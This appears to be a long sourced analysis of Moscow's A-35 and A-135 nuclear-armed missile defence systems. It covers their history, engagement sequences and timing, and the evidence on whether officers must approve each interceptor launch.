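# Automatic engagement in Moscow's nuclear-armed missile defences, the A-35 and A-135

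## Moscow's nuclear missile defences and the question of who decides

Two missile defence systems, the A-35 and its successor the A-135, have guarded Moscow since the 1970s. Each has radars to track an incoming warhead, computers to predict its path, and interceptor missiles to destroy it. Soviet engineers designed both to stop a nuclear warhead by detonating another nuclear weapon near it. The A-135 is still in service and, according to Khomenko's *Inside Moscow's A-135 Missile Shield, a Soviet-Era System Armed With Nuclear Interceptors*, still appears to rely on nuclear charges.

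Using the A-35 or A-135 would mean exploding a nuclear weapon above or near Moscow. The country's leaders would ordinarily make such a decision, but they would have little time to do so. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, and the closing battle "can last less than a minute", according to Major General Sergei Grabchuk, then commander of Russia's missile defence forces, in an interview relayed in DefenceTalk's *How Quickly Moscow's Defences Can Thwart Missile Attack*. Computers therefore run the engagement, the whole sequence from detecting a target to detonating the interceptor near it. A person could still be required to approve the launch, but some Russian accounts say no approval is needed once the crew has switched the system to combat mode.

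### Why the interceptors are nuclear

A ballistic missile burns its engines only for the first few minutes of flight. It then releases its warhead, which coasts through space and comes down at up to seven kilometres per second, according to Grabchuk. Gravity shapes most of that path, so a defender who has tracked the warhead on radar for a while can predict its position some minutes ahead and send an interceptor to meet it there, though timing the interceptor's arrival is the hard part.

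A Soviet test on 4 March 1961 shows how hard it is to destroy a warhead with an ordinary explosive charge. The interceptor's charge destroyed the target by bursting about 32 metres from it, according to figures in Military Review's *On March 4, 1961, the first anti-missile defense system in the Soviet Union was successfully tested*, a translated popular history. A warhead travelling at seven kilometres per second, faster than the 1961 target, covers that distance in under five thousandths of a second, so a very small timing error would cause a miss.

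A nuclear charge makes the margin much wider. Above the atmosphere there is no air to absorb X-rays, so a burst there can wreck a warhead far away. American designers of the period used the same principle in Spartan, a long-range interceptor. Time's *Nuclear Physics* describes a charge of about a megaton that gave off nearly 80 per cent of its energy as high-energy X-rays, and *Spartan*, a web page on the missile's history, puts the missile's killing range at up to several miles. That is more than a hundred times the distance in the Soviet test. The radars and computers of the 1960s were accurate enough for an interceptor that could miss by kilometres and still destroy its target.

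Decoys were another reason to use nuclear charges. Attackers learned to release light dummies alongside the real warhead, and one Soviet proposal after another failed at discrimination, which means telling warheads from decoys and debris. *Противоракетная оборона как фактор стратегических взаимоотношений СССР/России и США в 1945-2003 гг* (Podvig, 2004), a Moscow dissertation on missile defence in relations between the two powers, describes one proposed remedy. The designers of Aurora, a countrywide defence that never went ahead, wanted to set off a "clearing" nuclear explosion among the approaching objects and watch on radar which of them behaved like warheads. They found that even this did not fully solve the problem. *Missile defense in Russia* (Podvig, 2017) reports that Russian specialists have nonetheless remained sceptical of missile defence without nuclear charges.

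The A-35's interceptor carried a nuclear charge of several megatons, several hundred times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and its explosions could blind the system's own radars, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002). When Soviet experimenters set off nuclear charges at high altitude in 1961 and 1962, they found it exceptionally hard to track targets and interceptors through the bursts. A mistaken launch could therefore waste an interceptor and might also impair the radars' ability to track any missiles that followed. The Russian public and press later objected to keeping nuclear-armed interceptors so close to the city.

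### From System A to the A-135

The 1961 test was part of System A, an experimental complex that Grigory Kisunko's design bureau built at Sary-Shagan, a range on Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan. Gruntman (2018), in *The Man Who Shot Down a Long-Range Ballistic Missile*, calls it the first destruction of a long-range missile's warhead and traces both Moscow systems back to it.

Kisunko's bureau then designed the A-35, and construction around Moscow began in October 1962. The 1964 design had sixteen firing complexes on eight sites. The armed forces doubted the system throughout, and a Soviet assessment supported their doubts in 1970, as the United States began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads. It found that the A-35 could not protect Moscow from even a single missile. The military got construction stopped at eight complexes on four sites, with launchers for 64 interceptors.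 A modernized version, the A-35M, followed in the late 1970s.

American and Soviet leaders signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or ABM Treaty, in Moscow in 1972. It allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could hold no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at launch sites, all within a radius of 150 kilometres. A protocol of July 1974 cut the two areas to one, and the Soviet Union kept Moscow. The limits lapsed when the United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty mentions automation only in its ban on automatic or semi-automatic reloading of launchers. It does not address who must approve a launch or whether interceptors carry nuclear charges.

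The treaty did change the A-135, though. Its designers had planned launchers about 300 kilometres from Moscow and radars as far out as 600 kilometres. After 1972 they moved everything inside the permitted circle, assigned tracking and guidance to one large four-sided radar, the Don-2N near Sofrino, and added a fast short-range interceptor to the long-range one. A short-range interceptor meets its target late and close to the city, which leaves less time for a human decision.

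The 1973 plan was for 32 long-range and 68 short-range interceptors, exactly the 100 the treaty allowed. By Podvig's 2017 count, the system entered service with 16 long-range 51T6s and 68 short-range 53T6s. The 51T6 was out of service by about 2006.

Histories give different dates for when each system entered service, largely because they date it from different events. Most of the dates below come from Podvig's dissertation; the last comes from other chronologies.

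| System | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A-35 | 1971 | Tests of the first complexes around Moscow |
| A-35 | December 1974 | Start of trial operation |
| A-35 | About 1977 | Formal acceptance into service |
| A-135 | December 1990 | Decree on "pilot joint operation", with industry engineers and the military running the system together |
| A-135 | February 1991 | Start of trial duty |
| A-135 | December 1995 | Start of combat duty |
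| A-135 | 1996 | Formal acceptance into service |

Some accounts instead say the A-135 entered combat duty in February 1995, the date of a presidential decree. None of these dates proves that the system was ready to fire. According to the dissertation, the A-35's launchers held dummy weights, and live missiles were never installed.

Planning for a successor, the A-235, dates back to a 1978 government decision. Its current form is unclear. Podvig describes a moderate upgrade of the A-135 called Samolyot-M and thinks the new interceptors may be non-nuclear. A related project, Nudol, may be mainly an anti-satellite weapon, but Hendrickx notes in *Aerostat* that analysts disagree about this.

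Soviet planners did not expect these systems to stop a full-scale attack. They estimated that the A-135, using all its interceptors, could intercept one or two intercontinental missiles. *Moscow missile defense undergoes upgrade*, an Air Recognition article citing the Russian outlet Gazeta.ru, reports that designers had concluded around 1970 that the systems should protect the capital from single, accidental or provocative strikes. This purpose makes it harder to require human consent before firing. A massive attack would probably follow a crisis in which leaders had time to raise readiness, but an accidental launch might come without warning, and a defence that needs several human decisions before it can fire could easily respond too late.

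### Where a human could say yes or no

A human could permit or prevent a nuclear intercept at four points of authorization. The examples that illustrate them are invented.

- Fitting the warheads. Technicians fetch the nuclear charges from a store and mount them on the interceptors. Until leaders order this, the system may be able to launch a missile but cannot cause a nuclear explosion.
- Ordering combat mode, the state in which the system may fire, as opposed to routine watch with firing disabled. A commander hears that missiles are on their way and tells the duty crew to enable firing.
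- Consenting to launch. The computer has a target and a firing solution, and it waits until an officer presses a button.
- Aborting an interceptor in flight. A few seconds after launch an officer learns that the target is a piece of a dead satellite, and sends a command that keeps the charge from exploding.

The question is which of these powers the Moscow crews had, and at what rank. There is public reporting on the warheads, at least. Podvig cites a report that the A-135's interceptors are normally kept without them, and that crews would fit them in what Russian usage calls a "threatening period".

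Writers on automated weapons usually say that a human is *in the loop* if a person must approve each engagement, and *on the loop* if the machine acts unless a person stops it. Requiring consent to launch puts a human in the loop, while the power to abort puts one on the loop if there is time to use it. Fitting warheads and ordering combat mode match neither term, because each is a permission granted for a whole period, before anyone knows what target will appear. A defence that requires only these two permissions could be under strict political control until the order for combat mode and under nobody's control a minute later. Accounts of the Moscow systems are easy to misread partly because both descriptions of such a defence would be true.

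### What "automatic" can mean

The word "automatic" is even more ambiguous, because it can describe calculating the target's path, guiding the interceptor, launching it, or giving permission to launch. Computers have calculated target paths since System A, and this raises little concern. Letting them give permission to launch would be far more serious.

An English text on pereplet.ru of a report on the 1961 test describes an interception that was automatic from calculation to detonation. The Dunai-2 long-range radar fed data to the central computer, which calculated the target's trajectory, refined it continuously and directed the precision radars. The computer also calculated the launcher's angles and the moment of firing. The interceptor launched "by the computer order" and flew to the target under the guidance algorithm. At a height of 25 kilometres, the computer on the ground commanded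 its charge to explode. Permission to fire was not automatic, however, and "by the computer order" does not mean that the machine decided to open fire. The trials ran to a schedule, and people had set up the target missile, chosen a conventional explosive charge and put the system into operation knowing what was coming.

American descriptions are easy to misread in the same way. *Spartan* describes a single radar controlling the missile's launch, guidance and warhead detonation. That identifies the source of the signals, but not which officer had to agree before the radar could send them.

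The Russian claims depend on the phrase *fully automatic mode*, which means only that once the crew has switched the system to combat mode, computers carry out the engagement from detection to detonation without further human action. People would still have to authorize the warheads and order combat mode. The stronger claim, that the computers also authorize the launch, needs evidence about rules and locks as well as about computers.

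No operating instructions for the A-35 or A-135 appear to be public, though Russian designers and veterans have written a good deal and a crew manual may yet turn up among their writings. The other evidence consists of designers' memoirs, officers' statements, papers from Soviet archives and the physical constraints of the intercept, and some of it is more useful than the rest. A designer knows what the equipment could do but may never have seen the crew's orders. An officer giving an interview to the army's newspaper has reason to make the defence sound quick and reliable.

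In his dissertation, Podvig complains of how little open information exists on the missile defence projects of the 1970s and 1980s. He treats decisions to build or cancel a weapon as the most reliable guide to what Soviet institutions wanted, because they rarely explained themselves in public. This is a good method for studying why the A-135 exists, but a weaker one for determining whether a launch needs human consent, because the same console can be used under a rule that an officer must press the button or a rule that he must leave it alone. Physics can settle some cases. If the last moment for launching comes before a person can read a screen and respond, no rule could have put a useful human decision at that point.

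## How the A-35 engaged a target

The A-35 inherited its method from System A, the experimental complex at Sary-Shagan where Soviet engineers first had a computer control an interception. General Nikolai Ostapenko, one of two deputies to Kisunko who ran the trials there, later worked on every stage of the A-35. He discussed both systems in an interview with Малашевич, in *Исповедь Главного конструктора*. He declined to discuss the A-135 because he had no part in it, so his remarks on automation concern only the two older systems.

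### System A and the first computer control

When work on missile defence began in 1953, every Soviet computer was either an experimental model or not yet fully debugged, and most people thought of computers as better calculators, according to Барский and Ревич in *Вычислительная техника и программирование в ЦНИИ 45 Министерства обороны (1960-1990)*, a history of the institute that the defence ministry founded to model the A-35. Kisunko built his plans around computers anyway. Ostapenko says that in System A, computers controlled the system for the first time as well as doing its arithmetic.

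System A's central computer, the M-40, sent its results straight to the radars, the launcher and the interceptor, without a person first deciding what to do with them. Гаврилин (2018), an engineer who served at one of the radars, recalls in the memoir *Сбивать ракеты научились…* that the antennas the computer pointed weighed tens of tonnes and turned so fast that standing beside one took strong nerves.

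System A needed three of these precision radars because its interceptor, the V-1000, carried an ordinary charge that threw out fragments. The V-1000 had to come within 50 to 75 metres of the warhead, and Kisunko's engineers thought it too risky to promise that with one radar. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, which it can do very accurately, but it is less good at measuring direction. At a range of 100 kilometres, an error of a tenth of a degree puts the target about 175 metres from its true position. Three radars at separate sites can avoid the problem by measuring only distance. If radar number i stands at the point (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) and measures a distance dᵢ, the target's position (x, y, z) has to satisfy three equations at once:

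(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)² = dᵢ², for i = 1, 2, 3

Three equations are enough to find three unknowns, although they also give a mirror-image solution below the ground. The computer had to repeat such calculations continuously for both the warhead and the interceptor, which moved too fast for any human team to keep up.

The trials went badly at first. Telemetry showed that on 24 November 1960 a V-1000 passed close enough to a warhead to destroy it, but its charge failed to do so. The engineers switched to another charge, and then eleven more launches failed because components broke down. The attempt of 4 March 1961 began with a ban on radio emissions, followed by a computer failure. The display board then showed the V-1000's launch, its detonation and the destruction of the warhead. Ostapenko says the staff learned what was happening from the board. He says System A then worked without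 a fault in 11 launches against warheads and 18 for other purposes.

The A-35's designers chose a nuclear charge, so its interceptors did not need to be as accurate. Tests on System A in 1961 confirmed that a single guidance radar would be good enough. A firing site could therefore guide its own interceptors without relying on two other distant sites.

### The equipment around Moscow

Ostapenko lists the A-35's final components as a main command-computing centre, four Dunai long-range radars, eight two-channel firing complexes, the A-350 interceptors and a data transmission system joining everything together. Twenty-nine computers of a type called the 5E92b did the calculating. Each firing complex had:

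- a command post
- one radar to track the target
- two radars to track and guide interceptors
- two launch positions with four launchers each.

The defence ministry wanted the A-35 to repel eight American Titan-2 and Minuteman-2 missiles, and it treated each missile as a "paired target" consisting of a warhead and the rocket body that had carried it. Барский and Ревич trace the phrase to the System A trials, in which engineers found that on long flights the rocket's last stage could end up in front of the warhead after separation. A radar would then detect two objects on almost the same path, and the computer could not simply treat the leading one as the warhead.

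The A-35 seems to have dealt with this by attacking both the body and the warhead. Its eight complexes had two guidance radars each and could direct interceptors at sixteen objects, enough for eight such pairs. The acceptance trials also suggest this approach, since success in June 1970 meant intercepting both objects. It was expensive, but it meant the computers did not have to identify the real warhead.

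### From detection to detonation

An engagement began at the Dunai radars, near Kubinka and Chekhov outside Moscow. The radars searched a sector of sky, and their computers reported any object on a ballistic path. These radars belonged to the A-35, and Ostapenko insists that the national early-warning system was a separate project.

Colonel Mikhail Tyurin, who became chief engineer at Kubinka in 1977, gives the best account of what people did at this stage. His recollections appear in Поздеев (2019), in *Зона ответственности*, a memorial volume for General Yuri Votintsev, the first commander of the Soviet missile and space defence forces. Tyurin writes mostly about repairs. The two radars at Kubinka needed 68 working output stages for their transmitters, but when he arrived 43 of the 101 on site were damaged, leaving too few. A transmitter ran for barely ten hours between failures. The firing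 complexes could not work without long-range detection, so keeping the transmitters running was probably the crew's largest contribution to any engagement.

The radars also reported missiles that did not exist. During state trials this happened about once every 500 hours, or every three weeks. Votintsev told the crews to eliminate such reports, and Tyurin's group reduced them more than tenfold. Tyurin thought they could not be eliminated completely, because a radar set to ignore more false targets will also miss more real ones. He does not describe anyone checking a detection before it went to the command-computing centre.

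There might have been little time to check. In 1979 Soviet leaders learned that the United States planned to put Pershing-2 missiles in West Germany, and calculated that the missiles would reach Moscow in 10 to 12 minutes. The defence minister asked whether the forces could detect a launch within two or three minutes. Votintsev replied that the westward-facing Dunai-3U could do this for launches from northern and central West Germany, and officers at the station later modified its transmitters to cover the rest of the country. Detection that fast would have left seven to ten minutes for everything else.

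Computers at the command-computing centre then calculated each target's trajectory, predicted where the target would be when an interceptor could reach it, and assigned it to a firing complex. The centre at Aldan, the A-35's prototype at Sary-Shagan, had two sets of 5E92b computers, equipment for a command post and a clock service that synchronised the whole system. A ring of data links joined the centre to the radars and the launch position, according to *Воспоминания об истории КБ системного программирования*, a memoir by Моисеенко, an engineer who helped to run that equipment. The designers expected officers to be present, since they provided a command post. General Nikolai Rodionov, who later commanded the Moscow missile defence corps, writes that each complex had to intercept the pair assigned to it, but he does not say whether an officer had any part in the assignment.

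The firing complex then pointed its target radar at the incoming pair. Once an A-350 had left its launcher, one of the two guidance radars tracked it. The computers calculated course corrections to bring the interceptor to its target, and the guidance radar transmitted them by radio. The A-350 had a booster of four solid-fuel motors and a liquid-fuelled second stage with a separate engine for steering. It flew several times faster than the V-1000 and met its target above the atmosphere. The order to detonate the nuclear charge also came from the ground, through the same guidance radar.

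Neither Ostapenko nor the Votintsev volume's chapter on missile defence describes a step between the assignment and the A-350's launch at which an officer had to consent, or a rule that made consent unnecessary. Both accounts were written long afterwards, and the work was secret. Major General Alexander Kubarev, who headed the corps's department of combat algorithms and programs, says he kept no notes because of the secrecy.

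The closest thing to a direct statement about automatic engagement comes from Ivan Penchukov, who long headed the institute that modelled the A-35. Барский and Ревич quote him as saying that this was the first large system to run its combat cycle automatically, without operating staff intervening. He refers only to "the ABM system", but given his institute's original task, he probably meant the A-35 or A-35M. Votintsev also calls the A-35 fully automated when he describes its state trials. Penchukov's description could cover every step from detection to detonation, but it is unclear whether a commander had to do something before the cycle started, or whether Penchukov would have counted a commander among the operating staff.

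Penchukov was explaining why his institute had to test the software so thoroughly. Nobody could test the A-35 against a real full-scale attack, and live trials could cover only parts of it. His staff built simulators that fed imaginary attacks into the system in real time, and adjusted them to match the results of live firings. The forces also set up departments like Kubarev's, in which officers specialised in the combat programs. If the crew had little to do during an engagement, the people who wrote and checked these programs had already made many of the decisions.

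On 9 June 1970, with a state commission watching, duty crews intercepted a warhead and its rocket body in what Georgi Troshin, a veteran and biographer of Kisunko, calls "combat duty" mode. Troshin credits the crews with the interception but does not say which actions they took.

In November 1978, six months after the modernized system went on duty, an accident during a test sent a false report of a mass missile attack to the main command post of the Soviet air defence forces. Engineers were using a simulator at Kubinka to generate the attack and test changes to the combat programs. The duty engineer at the corps command post had forgotten to disconnect the output to the data transmission system first. Tyurin, who received a formal warning over the affair, says the engineer's written instructions required him to do so. At least one person at a console could therefore stop data from going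 further, but his duty to do so concerned tests and does not show whether anyone had to approve a launch. Tyurin does not mention any response from the firing complexes, whose launchers held dummy weights at the time.

### Why several warheads defeated the A-35

By the time much of the A-35 was built, American missiles no longer fitted the system's definition of a target. The new missiles each carried three to ten warheads, light and heavy decoys, and transmitters to jam the radars. According to Гаврилин (2008), in *Эпоха «классической» ракетно-космической обороны*, decoys and jamming made the A-35 out of date by the time it was ready.

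The original algorithm assigned one firing complex to each missile, and each complex could guide two interceptors. A missile with ten warheads would present eleven objects, counting its last stage. Even if the radars tracked all eleven perfectly and the system fired at no decoys, attacking every object would take six of the eight complexes. To ignore decoys, the system would have had to distinguish them from warheads, which the A-35's designers had avoided by treating every missile as a pair of objects, a warhead and a last stage. Faster computers of the same kind, running the same program, would not have helped much.

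According to Malashevich's interview, Kisunko proposed rewriting the general algorithm for tracking targets while altering the equipment only slightly. Ministry officials tried to stop the work at the end of 1974. Kisunko appealed to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and in June 1975 the government let the work continue with the smaller goal of intercepting one missile with a multi-element payload. Kisunko lost his post soon afterwards, and others completed the A-35M.

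According to Rodionov, each complex had previously dealt with its own pair, but in the A-35M a second command-computing centre controlled all the complexes together to intercept one complicated target. The military also added new long-range radars to widen the area of search. In effect, the A-35M gave up the ability to engage eight simple missiles separately in order to engage one modern missile with all its complexes. In Pozdeev's volume, Troshin judges that it could intercept a group containing both warheads and decoys, but not yet missiles that carried many separate warheads and countermeasures against missile defence. He does not say how many warheads were too many. Votintsev says only that it could destroy complicated missiles within certain limitations. Neither man explains whether the computers picked out the warheads or spread nuclear bursts across the whole group.

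Troshin also says that the A-35M's algorithm was the first to provide fully automated, centralized combat control. Centralization probably left less room for officers at the firing complexes to intervene. Under the old arrangement, an officer who held back one complex would have spared one pair of objects, but the A-35M's central computers divided a single group of targets among all eight complexes, so a delay at any of them could have spoiled the plan for the rest. Any useful human decision would have had to come from the centre, preferably before the computers began dividing up the targets.

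### Argun

Ostapenko's strongest statement about automation concerns a different complex, called Argun. Kisunko's bureau began work on this multichannel firing complex in 1965 and made Ostapenko its chief designer. The bureau was building a test version at Sary-Shagan and hoped to add three such complexes to the A-35 as a second stage.

Argun was meant to handle large numbers of objects at once. Its target radar could follow up to 100 elements of a complicated target, and its guidance radar could direct 24 interceptors at the same time, compared with two for an ordinary A-35 complex. Ostapenko says that Argun fully automated all control, from detecting targets to destroying them, and that this required more computing power than any Soviet machine could supply. The designers ordered a new computer, the 5E53, and planned to use five of them.

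By the end of 1971 engineers had installed and adjusted everything except the five computers, which never arrived, and the new A-351 interceptors. The radio industry ministry then stopped paying for the computers and interceptors, and by early 1973 it had halted the whole project. Demolition crews blew up the finished launch positions, and the guidance radar went to a military academy in Kyiv.

The target radar remained in use to measure test flights, but it had no interceptors to guide. According to Moiseenko, a group of young programmers in Novosibirsk wrote new software for it in less than a year, using two sets of the older 5E92b computers. Ostapenko writes that with those computers the radar could follow 13 elements of a target instead of 100.

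His sentence about full automation therefore describes what Argun would have done if the ministry had let him finish it. Argun never fired an A-351, and none of the eight complexes around Moscow was an Argun. The sentence does show that by the late 1960s Kisunko's designers wanted a machine that could handle an entire engagement. Evidence for automation in the A-35 that the army operated has to come from Penchukov, Votintsev and Troshin, none of whom says who, if anyone, had to agree to a launch.

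## How the A-135 engages a target, and how much time it leaves

The A-135 does much of what Kisunko's designers had wanted Argun to do. One radar follows many objects at once, and one group of computers can guide dozens of interceptors. But other designers did most of the work on the new system. Kisunko entered Istra-2, a radar related to Argun, in the competition for the main radar, but it lost to the Don-2N, from the Mints radio-engineering institute in Moscow. Anatoly Basistov became chief designer of the whole system.

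The most detailed technical description is Missilery.info's *Anti-missile ORS-1/53T6 of ABM complex А-135/ RTC-181 "Amur" /5G60*, a page compiled from Russian books and articles and roughly translated into English. It gives timings for some of the equipment to a tenth of a second but seldom identifies who, if anyone, starts each step.

### From the alert to the launch

An engagement begins when satellites detect a missile launch and radars along Russia's borders then track the missile, General Grabchuk said in the interview that DefenceTalk relayed from the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*. If the missile is heading for Moscow, this early-warning system sends target designations, which direct the Moscow radar to it, and the missile defence "begins its combat cycle".

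The Don-2N normally runs at low power. According to *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*, a hobbyist compilation, sirens sound when combat mode begins, and the station switches to its own generators and starts its cooling systems. The compiler guesses that anyone outdoors then has 15 to 20 seconds to reach shelter before the radar starts transmitting. Such a powerful radar probably needs some delay of this kind, so the order for combat mode has to come well before the first launch.

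*Tour of Russia's Missile Defense Facilities* (Weitz, 2011) offers some evidence about who gives that order. It describes a visit to the Don-2N radar with Major General Vladimir Derkach, first deputy commander of Russia's Space Forces. Derkach told the visitors that the radar's command and control system operates automatically once the General Staff authorizes it to do so. By this account, a human gives permission at the start of the engagement, but further permission could still be required later. The account is Weitz's paraphrase of a general's remarks to foreign guests.

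The radar then searches for the target. Each of its four sides has a round antenna that tracks targets and interceptors, and a square one that sends commands to the interceptors. Together the four sides cover the whole sky. In February 1994 the American space shuttle Discovery released small metal spheres to test how well radars could detect debris. Missilery.info reports that only the Don-2N plotted the path of a sphere five centimetres across, from 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres away.

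The computers must next distinguish warheads from decoys, which is hard in space because there is no air to slow a light balloon more than the warhead released with it. They can still compare how the objects reflect radar and how they move. Grabchuk says they do this continuously and select targets at ranges of several thousand kilometres. Discrimination is easier in the atmosphere, where air slows a light decoy much more than a heavy warhead, but by then the warhead is less than a minute from the ground.

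The 5K80 command-computing centre assigns interceptors to targets. Moiseenko, whose bureau wrote the radar's software, places the centre inside the Don-2N building. Before an upgrade, the system could guide 36 interceptors at once, 16 of the long-range 51T6 and 20 of the short-range 53T6. Weitz saw a large situation display and telephones. A commander could presumably watch an engagement there and call his superiors, but this does not establish whether the computers needed his approval to proceed.

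If an officer had to consent to each launch, the obvious point would be the command Missilery.info calls "Enabling Missile Preparation". After this command, the equipment zeroes the range measurement, sends steering angles to the interceptor, calculates when to launch and counts down. The launch is too fast for anyone to reconsider. The 53T6 must leave the silo within one second of the start command, so the 25-tonne silo cover has to open in a fraction of a second. Missilery.info does not specify whether an officer or a computer gives the preparation command, and the rest of the sequence would look the same either way.

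### Guiding the 53T6, and whether anyone could stop it

The 53T6 weighs ten tonnes, and its engine accelerates it to 5.5 kilometres per second in four seconds. The Don-2N tracks a transponder on the missile and steers it by radio. In early tests, hot ionized gas around the missile blocked the antennas at its base. Engineers had no reliable radio contact until the seventeenth launch, after they had moved the antennas to the sides. Contact is still poor or absent while the engine burns, so the autopilot follows the last steering angles it received before launch.

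Radio guidance takes over when the engine stops. Small motors correct the missile's course until the nose section separates and flies on without steering. By some accounts, the nose carries a nuclear charge of about 10 kilotons, far smaller than the A-35's. The order to detonate probably comes from the ground, as it did on the A-35, since the radio link carries commands other than steering.

These details leave almost no time to abort an interceptor in flight, which is one of the four points of authorization. By Missilery.info's figures, the 53T6 reaches a height of 30 kilometres in six seconds, which leaves two seconds of dependable radio contact. Those figures do not quite fit together, because a missile that accelerates steadily to 5.5 kilometres per second over four seconds covers 11 kilometres in that time and needs about three and a half seconds more to reach 30. Either way, an officer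 would have only two to four seconds to learn that the target was harmless, decide to abort and send the command. For a target 80 kilometres away, the officer would have about twelve seconds.

The 51T6 may have been easier to stop. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* says the missile could switch targets in mid-flight, so the ground station could presumably also have steered it away from a target.

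### The programs, the computers and the tests

Moiseenko ran a software bureau that moved from Novosibirsk to Gomel, in Soviet Belarus, in the mid-1970s. Its programmers, many of them recent graduates, wrote the Don-2N's software from algorithms that engineers at the Mints institute had devised. They had no Elbrus, the computer the software would run on, so at first they worked on three other computers that imitated one. A separate team at NIIRP, the institute that had developed Kisunko's losing radar, wrote the programs for the command-computing centre. If any program required an officer's consent before launch, it was probably one of NIIRP's. Veterans of the Gomel bureau would know how the radar tracked a target but might know little about the rules for firing.

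The A-135 first used the Elbrus-1 computer, which performed 15 million operations per second, and then the Elbrus-2, which performed 125 million according to Missilery.info. Moiseenko writes that the radar and the command-computing centre each had a ten-processor Elbrus. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* instead lists four Elbrus-2s in the command post, each with twice the speed Missilery.info reports, and suggests that the lower figure describes early prototypes. In the early 2000s engineers replaced the Elbrus-2 with a network of Elbrus-90 micro servers.

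Engineers tested the system at Sary-Shagan, using a version of the radar with only one side. In April 1982 an interceptor passed about 50 metres from a medium-range missile at a range of 40 kilometres, which was easily close enough for a nuclear charge. The radar's published angular error of 0.06 degrees would produce a similar miss, 42 metres, at that range.

Accounts of the next major trials, from March to October 1987, contradict each other. Missilery.info reports that the system met its specification. Podvig, on his blog Russian strategic nuclear forces, writes that the tests showed it needed serious work, and that the defence ministry refused to accept it and returned it to industry. His version is more convincing, because Missilery.info itself records modifications and another round of tests in 1988, and Moiseenko recalls many changes to equipment and programs before the state trials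 of 1989. Those trials, at Sary-Shagan, ended successfully that December, after three launches of the 51T6 and four of the 53T6.

None of these accounts explains what went wrong in 1987. We would learn much more about automatic engagement from a fault in the programs that sorted or assigned targets than from a fault in the engine. Over its lifetime the test complex launched 56 interceptors and ran 1,900 simulations. Confidence that the computers could handle a large attack must have rested mainly on the simulations, as it had with the A-35.

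### Minutes of warning

Dividing the Don-2N's detection range by a warhead's speed gives a rough estimate of how long the crew has after the radar first detects the warhead. At 7 kilometres per second, the top speed Grabchuk gives, the estimate depends heavily on which published range is used.

| Distance at first detection | Where the figure comes from | Time to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 to 1,500 km | Missilery.info, lower range | 2.9 to 3.6 minutes |
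| 2,000 km | Upper end of the 1994 sphere test | 4.8 minutes |
| 2,500 km | Estimate in *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* | 6.0 minutes |
| 3,700 km | Missilery.info, higher range | 8.8 minutes |

Missilery.info also gives a warning time of up to nine minutes, which agrees with the longest range, though one figure may have been calculated from the other.

The table slightly understates the time available because its calculation assumes a straight path and a constant speed. An intercontinental warhead follows a curve and travels more slowly near the top of it. On an ordinary flight of 10,000 kilometres, it would take about ten minutes to arrive from 3,700 kilometres away and about five from 2,000.

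The crew should also learn of the attack well before the Don-2N detects anything. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) lists Voronezh early-warning radars with reported ranges of 4,200 to 6,000 kilometres. A warhead takes 14 minutes to cover 6,000 kilometres at the same speed. The radars stand near Russia's borders, so many are well forward of Moscow. Satellites may report the launch even earlier.

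Grabchuk's figure of less than a minute for the battle covers only the final exchange, when interceptors are in the air. He also says the combat work takes "several dozen minutes", which must include nearly the whole flight of an intercontinental missile and possibly some preparation before it. Press reports that Moscow's defences need less than a minute leave out all the earlier work, when a human decision would fit most easily.

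### Seconds after the decoys fall behind

The system has much less time if its computers can separate warheads from decoys only in the atmosphere. Suppose that this becomes possible at a height of 100 kilometres and that the warhead descends at 23 degrees to the horizontal. The height depends on the decoys, because a balloon falls behind the warhead sooner than a heavy dummy does. The angle is roughly what the standard formula gives for a minimum-energy trajectory with a range of 10,000 kilometres.

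The warhead travels (100 − h) / sin 23° kilometres as it descends from 100 kilometres to a height of h kilometres. If h is 45, it travels about 141 kilometres, which takes 20 seconds at 7 kilometres per second. The interceptor's flight has to fit into the same 20 seconds. The next table is for an interceptor assumed to fly straight up, accelerating steadily for four seconds and then holding its speed.

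| Height of intercept | Time since the warhead passed 100 km | Interceptor's flight | Time left before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| 30 km | 26 s | 7.5 s | 18 s |
| 15 km | 31 s | 5 s | 26 s |

In the time shown in the last column, the radar has to observe how the objects slow down, and the computers have to sort them, assign interceptors and prepare the launch. A target off to one side would leave less time, because the interceptor would have farther to fly. Waiting for the warhead to come lower gains a few seconds but brings the nuclear explosion closer to the city. An alert officer could press a button in the time that remained, but could hardly check whether the computer had picked the right object.

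Published figures also differ on whether the 53T6 can reach 45 kilometres. Missilery.info lists heights of 5 to 30 kilometres, but quotes Basistov's claim that the missile could reach three times its certified height. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* credits a modernized version with intercepts well above 50 kilometres, and the National Academy of Sciences report cites Russian experts' estimates of up to 80 kilometres. Grabchuk said in January 2021 that modernization would increase the range and height of engagement, according to Interfax's *Modernization of Moscow's missile defense system not affected by coronavirus*.

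Intercepting at a greater height does not necessarily give a person more time to decide. An interceptor takes about 16 seconds to reach 80 kilometres, so to meet a warhead there it would have to launch about nine seconds before the warhead came down to 100 kilometres. At launch, the atmosphere would not yet have revealed any decoys. The extra height is therefore useful only if the computers can already identify the warhead in space, or if the commander is willing to fire at everything.

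The system would leave considerably more time if its computers identified the real warheads earlier. At 1,000 kilometres away, the warheads would be 143 seconds from arrival, and about two minutes would remain after allowing for an intercept at 30 kilometres and the interceptor's flight. An officer could judge one or two targets in that time. If he had to check 30 objects, the number the Don-2N could track before its upgrade, he would have about four seconds for each.

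So the case against requiring a person's consent for each target depends more on discrimination (telling warheads from decoys) than on the radar's range. If Grabchuk is right that the system does this at several thousand kilometres, that undermines the argument that there is no time for a person to consent. But Soviet designers had struggled with discrimination for decades, and Grabchuk was speaking to the army's newspaper. It seems safer to assume that some decoys would get past early sorting, at least in an attack by a country that had worked hard on them.

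### What the 51T6's withdrawal changed

The A-135 originally had two chances to stop a target. The 51T6 could intercept a target above the atmosphere, and the 53T6 could attack whatever got through. The system has depended on the 53T6 alone since the 51T6 was withdrawn. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* puts the withdrawal as early as 2003, and DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* puts it as late as 2007.

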